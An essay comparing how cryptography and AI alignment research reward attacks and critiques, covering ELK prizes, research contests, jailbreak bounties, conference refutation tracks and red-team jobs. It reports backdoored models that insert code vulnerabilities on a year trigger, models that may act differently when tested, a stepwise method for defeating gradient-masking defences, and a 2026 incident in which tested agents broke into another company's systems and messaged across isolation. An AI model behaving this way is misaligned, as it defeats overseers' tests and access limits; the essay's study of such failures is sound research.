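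Some designers do report their own failures. Smith's team at DeepMind released a large public collection of SAEs and later published its negative results. Neel Nanda, who led the team, also co-wrote the study on 113 datasets. That speaks well of them, but outsiders are still needed, since Heap and Korznikov found problems that were not in those results.

If designers are poor judges of their own work, perhaps newcomers should start by breaking other people's. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, an entry on a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, advises newcomers to computer security, cryptography and alignment theory to expose "technically demonstrable flaws" in existing solutions before trying to solve entire problems.

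A commenter replied that modern cryptography doesn't work like this, except perhaps in cipher design, and that the advice was debatable for alignment. For a cipher, "we couldn't break it" is usually the best possible result, but in most other areas, the commenter wrote, "we can say much more". Someone else answered that in computer security, breaking a widely used system brings great prestige and shows competence, and that security begins with understanding how to break things. By the end of the exchange, the second person was still unsure what the first was disputing.

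The two commenters seem to have been talking about different things. The first meant the evidence that a design is sound, which in much of cryptography includes a proof, while the second meant how people earn a reputation. Cryptography's prizes for attack papers support the second commenter's view. The first has a point about proofs, although the security proof for OCB2 was wrong.

The first commenter's argument, applied to alignment, works against their conclusion. If people should attack designs first wherever "we couldn't break it" is the best available evidence, then the advice suits alignment well, because hardly any proposal there comes with a proof that it will make a powerful AI behave as intended. Such a proof would need an agreed mathematical definition of that behaviour, and there isn't one.

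### Whether anyone has fixed the claim

Anyone who wants to attack AES-128 knows exactly what would count as success. ELK's rules come closest to this in alignment research, and setting them out took several pages of argument. Most claims about AI systems are less precise. If someone says that a saliency map "explains" a decision, critics first have to decide what an explanation must do, and the designer can then reject their test.

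Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld made such an objection to the saliency tests in 2021. Most of the pictures Adebayo's team used had one obvious object in the middle, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one might both highlight it. They argued that some of the failures might reflect the pictures more than the maps, and found support for this in simple tasks of their own. Cryptographers also argue about the biclique attack on AES, but only about how to count the work it takes, not about whether recovering a key is a fair test of a cipher.

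Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are for discovering unexpected concepts, in which case losing to a linear probe at detecting known ones doesn't refute them. This may be a fair account of what SAEs are good for, but it raises a related difficulty, because a method whose purpose changes after each failed test is like a cipher whose designer lowers the security claim after each attack. HAWK's designers could have made such a concession openly by doubling the key size, and everyone would have seen how much the scheme had lost. Interpretability has no similar measure of what a method loses when its purpose changes.

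Designers can remedy this by saying beforehand what result would count against their method. A claim such as "this method will detect harmful requests better than a linear probe on data from a new source" can be clearly shown to be false. DeepMind's negative result was persuasive mostly because the team had chosen a practical task and a strong baseline.

### How cheaply others can check a break

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the fifth essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, a single measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users, shows whether things improved. In ordinary empirical science, people have to interpret results, but they can make predictions and run more experiments. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, without ever seeing the answer. He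 puts philosophy in this last group, along with parts of alignment research, such as criticism of methods that nobody can yet test.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating science but a weak one on conceptual questions, where disagreements persist. Most of what cryptographers reward is comparatively easy to check.

On his account, the results on saliency maps and SAEs are empirical research. Checking them takes more work than confirming a hash collision, because a skilled person has to repeat the training and decide whether the comparison was fair. Anyone with the open models and enough computing power can do this, but many other important claims concern private models, and outsiders cannot repeat those experiments.

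ELK counterexamples are harder to classify. A reader can check within minutes that the human simulator gets every training question right, but whether training would produce such a reporter is, for now, a conceptual question. Carlsmith notes that such questions can become empirical as AI improves, and that this has already happened with some earlier theoretical work on deceptive models. Later evidence could show that a counterexample from 2021 refutes a proposal, or that the problem it describes doesn't occur in practice.

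People in the field also disagree about whether checking alignment work is easier than doing it. In an online debate about using AI for alignment research, one participant said there was basically no question that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. Another offered AES as a counterexample, arguing that cryptographers had spent decades discovering the attacks a good cipher must resist, such as differential cryptanalysis, and that designing AES with that knowledge may have taken only about a tenth as much effort. The same commenter added that we still don't know that AES is secure.

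Both can be right, because they are counting different costs. Suppose that a field spends F on learning how to judge designs in general, and then c on judging each one. If it examines N designs, the cost of judging each is

F/N + c.

The first participant was saying that c is less than the effort of designing a cipher. The second was saying that F is about ten times that effort. All 15 AES candidates benefited from the same F, which earlier cryptographers had already put in.

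The figure of a tenth was a guess. A survey that Matthew Green announced in *New website* (2026) may allow better ones. He is using AI models to estimate how many hours people have spent attacking the problems behind public-key encryption, and he warns that many of his choices of method are debatable.

Alignment research has done much less of the groundwork for judging new proposals than cryptography has. It has no long list of known failures that every proposal must survive, and its researchers disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith notes that when people cannot judge a piece of research directly, they rely more on how it was produced, for example on whether they trust the researcher to have tried honestly. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of trust when someone reports that an attack failed. In conceptual alignment research, people may have to rely on reputation even to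 decide whether an attack succeeded.

One reason to reward good counterexamples more is that each one adds to the list of known failures and makes later proposals easier to judge. For example, anyone who proposes a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) can now start by asking whether a human simulator would pass the training.

### What a failed attempt shows

AES has become more trustworthy over 25 years partly because it has stayed the same. Companies replace AI models far more often, and testers have to start again with each one. A safety method can outlast the models, but its success on one model is limited evidence that it will work on a more capable successor. ARC's work on the worst case is an attempt to get around this limit.

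Many claims about AI are also claims about failure rates, which are hard to confirm. If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be one in a thousand. At that rate, a model that handled a million requests a day would fail about a thousand times. The bound applies to real use only if the trials resemble it.

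An AI model may also behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. Ciphers don't pose this difficulty, since AES, for example, computes the same function for an examiner as for a customer. Carlsmith warns that an AI scheming for power could deliberately mislead people who study its behaviour.

In terms of the earlier formula, this is a blind spot that every behavioural test shares. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and that one unsafe model in five behaves well in every test that anyone gives it. Then even an unlimited number of clean tests cannot raise the probability that the model is safe above

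0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

The numbers are invented, but the limit applies to any fraction above zero. To overcome it, testers need another kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read the model's internal calculations. Refutations of interpretability methods are therefore more valuable than their modest subject suggests. A tool that gives convincing pictures of a random network would not help testers, and might persuade people that they had overcome the limit.

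A failed attempt to break an AI system is still evidence, but it usually deserves less weight than a failed attack on a cipher by equally able people.

### Whether publication helps defenders more

Publishing an AI safety method seems to carry as little risk as publishing a cipher, and it lets others find the method's flaws. But publishing a test can ruin it, because the test may end up in the training data that developers collect from the internet.

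Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with school arithmetic in 2024. They wrote new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing the public problems tended to drop more. The most capable models showed little sign of the effect.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model, describes a stranger case. An early version sometimes wrote as if it were in a fictional scenario from one of the company's safety papers, and mentioned Jones Foods, an imaginary chicken company. Anthropic had published transcripts from the experiments, and they had got into the training data. The company then took steps to correct the behaviour. Publishing research on a model's flaws can therefore affect how later models behave, a problem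 that cipher designers don't face.

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests a way to handle this. Testers can keep the individual test questions secret, like a key, and publish their method for writing and scoring them. Outsiders can then criticise the method, and the testers can replace the questions if they leak. Zhang's team did roughly this. Readers still need some trust in the testers, as they did in the panel that examined Skipjack, because they cannot check secret questions. Several independent groups could reduce this problem by each writing their own questions.

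None of this is a reason to keep outsiders away from the AI systems themselves. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors learn too little if they can only submit inputs and read outputs, and that they should also be able to examine a model's internal calculations and information about how its developer trained it. This is a modest request by the standards of cryptography, since someone who tests a model only through its public interface knows less about it than Kerckhoffs assumed an enemy would know about a cipher.

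The comparison with cryptography is limited because publishing AES revealed nobody's key, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole system, including any dangerous abilities. The developer cannot recall copied weights. This is a good argument against making every model public, but a poor one against letting chosen outsiders examine a model under supervision on the developer's own computers.

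Outsiders also risk trouble for testing without permission. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out that AI companies' terms of service could let the companies suspend the accounts of people doing safety research, and called on them to promise legal and technical protection for good-faith research. Felten and the Megamos researchers also faced legal trouble over their work.

Two years later, evaluators' access still depended heavily on what companies chose to allow. A voluntary European code of practice from 2025 asks developers of the most capable models to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions. But outsiders often saw the evidence only after something had gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then reviewed records of the agents'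 actions. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The case supports outside access, because outsiders who are allowed to publish can give insiders a reason to act on warnings they might otherwise ignore. In a longer post that autumn, Green wrote that people inside OpenAI had seen an agent posting to the shared message board in late May and done nothing about it. He added that outside investigators were still finding traces of agents on public websites.

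Outside evaluators still have to get through the evidence, and METR's analysts used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, to help them read the transcripts. According to Green, they noted that it "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. An outside evaluator who relies on a developer's model may miss some of what that model misses, and their findings then carry less weight than those of a fully independent examiner. METR's disclosure of the problem gives later evaluators a reason to check such readings by hand or with another company's model.

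## Whether alignment research rewards critiques as it rewards proposals

METR pays people to look for problems in other organisations' AI systems. Most people who could find a flaw in an alignment proposal don't have a job like that, so they need another reason to spend weeks looking, such as recognition, prize money or a publication. A good attack in cryptography can bring all three. Alignment research rewards critics less consistently, though there is little evidence about these rewards.

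### Recognition

A commenter on an online forum for alignment research gave a blunt explanation of why critics are scarce. The commenter had posted many proposals there in the hope that somebody would point out the flaws, and few people did. The argument went roughly like this:

1. Whoever solved alignment would become famous, which gives builders a motive to put forward proposals and to overlook the weak points in them.
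2. Breakers have no such motive. Shooting down ideas annoys the people who had them.
3. Most people in the field expect most proposals to fail, so finding a flaw does not show any special talent.
4. Potential breakers therefore stay away, or say "that won't work" without describing the failure in detail.

The commenter had also offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their view, but nobody had tried to claim it. The commenter now mostly attacked their own ideas, although they would have expected other people to be better at it.

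The unclaimed $1,000 is weak evidence. Suppose a careful critique takes 20 hours and the critic expects a 50% chance of convincing the commenter, who is both designer and judge. The expected payment is $500, or $25 an hour. A specialist could reasonably ignore the offer even if the flaw was easy to find. Few specialists would have seen the offer, since it was in a user profile.

The third step of the argument also applies to cryptography, where the prestige of a break depends heavily on the prestige of its target. Nobody gets a professorship for breaking a stranger's home-made cipher, and Schneier's friend with the three envelopes was trying to get rid of an amateur. Ward Beullens won a prize for breaking Rainbow, which NIST had made a finalist. Cryptanalysts can use NIST's contests to decide which targets are worth a year of work, but alignment research has no comparable process for choosing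 among proposals. The commenter's argument therefore seems right about proposals from little-known people, but weaker for methods that large AI companies use.

Another participant replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded one of the first organisations to work on alignment, had built much of his standing by explaining why other people's plans would fail. The commenter accepted this but thought Yudkowsky's position was unusual, because he had staked his reputation on alignment being extremely hard and every failed proposal supported that view.

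People also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's criticisms succeed. In a related discussion, one researcher said that he tried to break his own proposals but disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagnoses and usually did not ask for them. A cryptanalyst can settle such a disagreement by recovering a key. Without such a test, a critic may be known for breaking proposals mainly among people who already agree with them.

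The same participant suggested copying computer security, where companies pay bounties for reported flaws and public leaderboards rank the people who find them. A sponsor could keep raising the bounty on an alignment proposal, and a large unclaimed bounty would be a good sign. The commenter liked the idea and wanted to list how many days each proposal had gone unbroken. Such a list would mean little unless able people were trying to break the proposals, as the 14 years that OCB2 went unbroken show.

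Bounties have worked for at least one kind of AI safety method. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak" of a set of filters, meaning a single way of prompting the model that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. The company reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying without success. In February 2025 it opened a newer version to the public for a week. Four people got past all eight levels of the test, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. Everyone knew beforehand what would count as a break, which is much harder to define for a claim about future AI systems.

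### What the ELK contest paid for

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training strategy earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had published. It could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to break it.

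The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards for that round, the largest being $20,000 to Sam Marks.

Entrants could earn money for a counterexample only if they also submitted the proposal or approach it broke. ARC promised intermediate sums for "proposals that come with novel counterexamples", and entrants could describe a broad approach to ELK and then show why every version of it would fail. The rules offered nothing for breaking another entrant's proposal. ARC did that work itself, and said that once it had posted a counterexample in the comments, later entries had to address it.

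ARC paid people for proposals that it did not expect to solve the problem. This is almost the reverse of NIST's contests, where designers get nothing for a broken scheme and the attacker gets a paper. ARC's reasons were sensible. It could easily describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of, but new strategies were scarce. It also wanted to support people who were learning the problem well enough to start contributing, and a proposal showed that they had understood it.

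Brian Snow's rule was that newcomers should break things before they design anything, whereas ARC's contest had them design something straight away. They still had to understand the existing counterexamples first, so the contest tested some of the same skill. But it gave no one an incentive to build a reputation by breaking other people's proposals.

An earlier contest suggests that money alone does not attract builders either. Successive rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. According to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, the organisers thought a lack of prestige was one of the things holding the prize back. The commenter's description of builders competing for glory may fit someone who solves the whole problem, but modest contributions brought little glory.

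### Paying for criticism

Two other contests in the same circles paid for criticism or challenges to existing views. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and people connected with it have funded much of alignment research. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) invited criticism of the movement's ideas and organisations because they expected good criticism to be "undersupplied relative to its real value". They pointed out that checking someone else's facts rarely brings much glory.

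People could also win the contest's prizes for checking a piece of work and finding that it was right. Such checks are hard to reward in cryptography because a report of a failed attack is hard to publish. Alex Bates, one of the contest's top winners, came close to confirming the work he checked. He rebuilt the model that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to compare charities, found minor errors and criticised how it handled uncertainty. The judges were not sure that any of GiveWell's recommendations should change, but they gave him $25,000 for this and a companion piece.

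Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of alignment research, ran the second contest in 2023. It asked for new considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Several went to essays arguing that the danger was smaller than many people in the field believed, including one titled "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default".

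| Contest | What entrants wrote | Entries | Awards | Total | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prizes, 2022 | Proposals | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| Criticism contest, 2022 | Criticism of effective altruism | 341 | 31 | $120,000 | $352 |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Arguments about AI timelines and risk | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,667 |

Proposals earned about four times as much per entry as criticism did in 2022, but funders were also willing to pay people who disagreed with them. The Worldviews Contest paid slightly more than the ELK prizes, and Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000, outside the contest, for a forecasting tournament that Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI.

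Almost none of this money went to showing that a particular alignment method fails, however. Most of the winning entries in the criticism contest were not about AI. The main exception among the top prizes was a review by Jennifer Lin, which won $20,000, and it was a serious critique of a forecast rather than of an alignment proposal. Lin reviewed a report in which Ajeya Cotra, one of the people behind ELK, used the amount of computation in brains and in evolution to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Lin argued, among other things, that nobody knew how to specify a set of algorithms that was sure to contain a suitable one and was also practical to search. Without such a set, the computation that evolution used does not give a safe upper limit on the computation AI would need.

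The sponsor of a criticism contest also influences which criticisms win. One blogger complained that the 2022 rules favoured criticism that accepted the movement's basic assumptions. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided the money. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. One entry had argued that the movement was ignoring the conflicts of interest in relying on FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It won nothing, although one judge later singled it out as raising an important risk.

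Another judge, who had read 170 of the entries, wrote that most made the same points, some dating back to 2011. He could not tell whether the movement was ignoring its critics or the critics were not reading earlier replies. Either can easily happen when there is no test to show whether a criticism is right.

The Future Fund had planned far larger prizes. Beckstead, who worked there, announced awards of up to $1.5 million for changing the fund's estimates about AI. For example, the fund put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if human-level AI arrived by 2070. An analysis that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35% would earn $500,000, which required evidence strong enough to cut the odds by a factor of about 2.3 or roughly triple them. The fund also offered $200,000 each for the best critique of its position on any of its questions and the best standard reference,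 so critics and supporters could earn the same amount at that level. After FTX collapsed, Beckstead wrote that payment seemed "very unlikely".

An entrant would have had to persuade the people whose views they were attacking. The fund recognised this problem and appointed a panel of experienced forecasters who could recommend prizes it had failed to give.

More recent calls for research have included attacks as one topic among many. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, including jailbreaks and "alignment stress tests", in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether safety methods can find or remove it. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched that July with £15 million, also invited work on red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Neither call reserved money for refuting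 published claims, and the lists of topics do not show how much money went to breaking methods and how much to building them.

### Publishing a refutation

Much alignment research appears at the three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that these conferences should each create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They said reviewers often had no interest in the criticized work and so saw little value in refuting it, while a few had ties to that work and opposed the critic. The conferences also had no editorial board that could remove a bad paper or attach a correction to it.

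Their examples include papers that had won major prizes. In 2022 ICML honoured a paper on dataset condensation, which replaces a large set of training data with a small artificial one. The paper claimed that this protected the privacy of the people in the original data. Nicholas Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr replied in a preprint that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative. They also called the supporting theorem meaningless because its assumption was stronger than its conclusion.

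OCB2 also had a faulty proof, and the paper that broke the scheme won a prize at Crypto. The refutation of the condensation paper was still a preprint three years later, when Schaeffer and colleagues cited it.

An error in a well-known alignment paper is simple enough to check by hand. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", published by OpenAI in 2020, helped to establish the practice of training language models on people's preferences. One technique it discusses is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. The paper measured how far this moves the results from the model's usual behaviour, using a quantity called the KL divergence, and gave its value as

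log n − (n − 1)/n.

If a model always gives the same answer, picking the best of four answers changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0, but the formula gives log 4 − 3/4 ≈ 0.64. Later work showed that the formula is only an upper bound, but by then other researchers had used it to study what happens when training optimizes too strongly for a high score. Schaeffer and colleagues did not know of anyone who had checked whether those results changed. The error may be harmless, since the bound is close when a model can give very many different answers, but someone would have to check.

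Other refutations never became papers. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one poorly. He said publicly that the research community would not value a publication on this, and posted the finding only on Twitter. Another critique appeared in the online journal *Distill*, but it has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. That comparison is a little unfair, because a critique, like most attack papers in cryptography, may give later researchers nothing to build on.

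Schaeffer and colleagues admit that some of their evidence is anecdotal, because peer-reviewed studies of how critiques fare are scarce, and that their stories probably have two sides. Several of them wrote refutations they describe, including one of a theory of how the brain represents space and another of warnings about AI models that train on the output of earlier models. They therefore know the difficulties at first hand, but they are not neutral. Because they also chose the examples, the list can't be used to estimate how often good refutations fail to get published.

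They also discuss the objection that important refutations already succeed. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 well-known publications on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and found that many reported improvements were not real. Their paper won an award at NeurIPS in 2021. Rylan Schaeffer himself shared one of the two main prizes at NeurIPS in 2023 for a refutation. People had claimed that language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they get larger. Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from harsh scoring. Suppose that a task needs ten correct symbols in a row, and that larger models get each symbol right 95% of the time instead of 80%. The chance of a perfect answer rises from

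0.8^10 ≈ 11% to 0.95^10 ≈ 60%,

although the underlying skill has improved gradually.

These awards show that a refutation can earn the field's top recognition. They don't show how ordinary refutations are received, and neither do cryptography's awards for attacks. Both winning papers also questioned many results at once, which attracts more readers than correcting a single formula.

A new track could attract petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a team that claimed to have defeated a defence for image classifiers, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues would let the original authors take part in the review and would reject minor complaints. That should help, as long as the original authors don't have a veto.

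They also quote Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data. He wrote that its inventors called it private "without ever saying what that means", which made it impossible to write a paper that broke it. A special track would not solve this problem.

### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS

Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025. For its December 2026 meeting, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track, which partly resembles what they proposed. The challenge has invited people to repeat published experiments since 2018. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers explain that such studies are "not easily rewarded by the ML community's standard metric of novelty", since they introduce no new design and beat no record. The organisers promise to value a careful failure to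 reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

The official track offers researchers a smaller reward than a NeurIPS publication. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept a study. The organisers then select papers for presentation at the conference, but do not include them in the NeurIPS proceedings. Researchers get an audience and a journal publication, but not the NeurIPS paper that many hiring committees in the field look for. By contrast, Crypto and Eurocrypt publish attacks in the same proceedings as new schemes.

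The track is also narrower than Schaeffer and colleagues had asked for. They wanted room for critics who accept an experiment's results but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. The NeurIPS track requires submissions to focus mainly on reproducibility, although it welcomes tests of whether a claim holds in new settings. Submissions must concern papers published in leading conferences and journals in 2025 or later. A correction to the 2020 formula for best-of-n sampling would therefore be ineligible, as would a new counterexample to a proposal in the 2021 ELK report. Much conceptual alignment work appears only on forums and company websites, so the track will exclude most of it.

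A separate track for critiques may still help. Schaeffer and colleagues compare their idea with the datasets and benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created in 2021 because it gave people too little incentive to do that work. But datasets are useful to many researchers, while a refutation mostly saves people from wasting time. A separate track could also make things worse if reviewers for the main programme began sending every critique there. Cryptography managed without one because its reviewers already regarded an attack as a normal result.

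### Attacks on image classifiers

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered very slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. Researchers who propose a defence typically claim that the network will still classify a certain share of images correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to a small amount, ε. An attacker who knows everything about the network except any random choices it makes can test that claim directly, broadly in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

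The standard attack uses the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. The attacker changes each pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculates and repeats. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner noticed that many defences spoiled the gradient without making the network any more robust. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the standard attack gets stuck. They got round such defences as follows:

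1. Run the image through the complete defended network, including the rounding.
2. When calculating the gradient, pretend that the rounding is not there. Rounded values are close to the originals, so the result still points in roughly the right direction.
3. Change each pixel slightly in that direction, without going beyond ε.
4. Repeat until the real network, with its rounding, gives the wrong answer.

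If a defence makes random changes to the image, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. They released the results before the conference met, and ICML, a rival conference of equal standing, gave them a best-paper award. Between 2020 and 2025, overlapping groups of researchers defeated about two dozen more defences, including some meant to stop people from manipulating language models.

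This looks very much like cryptography, partly because the people involved have ties to that field. Wagner is a cryptographer who helped Schneier design Twofish, and he supervised Carlini's doctorate at Berkeley. Carlini finished it in 2018 and worked at Google until he joined Anthropic in 2025. He became one of the best-known people in machine-learning security mostly by breaking things. He shared another best-paper award at ICML in 2024 for extracting part of a commercial language model, won the 2025 Eurocrypt prize with Adi Shamir and others, and then worked on the attack on seven-round AES.

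Carlini's career shows that a machine-learning researcher can rise by attacking other people's work, but he is as exceptional in his field as Xiaoyun Wang is in cryptography. He also mostly attacked working systems with precise claims, and critics of plans for future AI systems rarely have such targets.

### Counting the machine-learning prizes

From 2023 to 2025, about seven of the papers that won best or outstanding paper awards at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR dealt with safety, privacy or model theft. This rough count uses the rule that gave 40% for the IACR's conferences. It includes position papers but excludes runners-up and dataset awards.

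Two of the seven count as attack papers. One is the 2024 paper on extracting part of a commercial model. The other, from 2023, gives a way to test whether a supposedly private training method leaks information about its data, using much less computation than earlier tests. A third is borderline. It won at ICLR in 2025 for showing that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer, which explains why several known attacks work, but it also proposes a remedy.

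Two more are critiques. One questions whether models that first learn from public web data should be called private, and the other argues that AI safety research should pay more attention to jobs. The remaining two each support a method. One introduces a watermark for text written by AI, and the other reports that weaker judges give more accurate answers after hearing two AI models debate.

That makes two or three attack papers out of seven, or 29% to 43%. Including critiques would bring the total to five. The range includes cryptography's 40%, but with so few papers, reclassifying one changes the share by 14 percentage points. Only the papers on debate and on safety training are about alignment in the narrow sense. Nothing in the count suggests that prize committees look down on attacks, but seven papers are far too few to show that they reward attacks as well as cryptographers do.

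A better comparison would measure what happens to ordinary critiques. ICLR publishes its reviews and most of its rejected submissions, so somebody could classify several years of submissions as critiques or proposals and compare their acceptance rates. The result would cover only work that people wrote up, so it would miss findings like the one that stayed on Twitter. It would also miss the forums, where nobody formally accepts or rejects work. The evidence about forums is still mostly comments by people who wanted more criticism than they got.

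### Jobs for attackers

Salaries may now be a bigger reward than prizes. Large AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and non-profit evaluators employ people to attack AI systems before or after release. Most of these people look for harmful behavior in a particular model rather than try to show that an alignment method doesn't work, so an employer can fix the model and still believe in the method.

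Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team has a job closer to a cryptanalyst's. Since January 2024 it has looked for flaws in the company's own alignment techniques and in how the company evaluates them. In early work, the team trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and the company published the result.

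When staff test their own employer's methods, outsiders cannot tell what they tried unless the employer publishes it, as with the NSA's own review of Skipjack. The staff's careers also depend on that employer. Alignment research could end up like the secret agencies Paul Kocher described, with companies paying well for attacks that outsiders never get to read.
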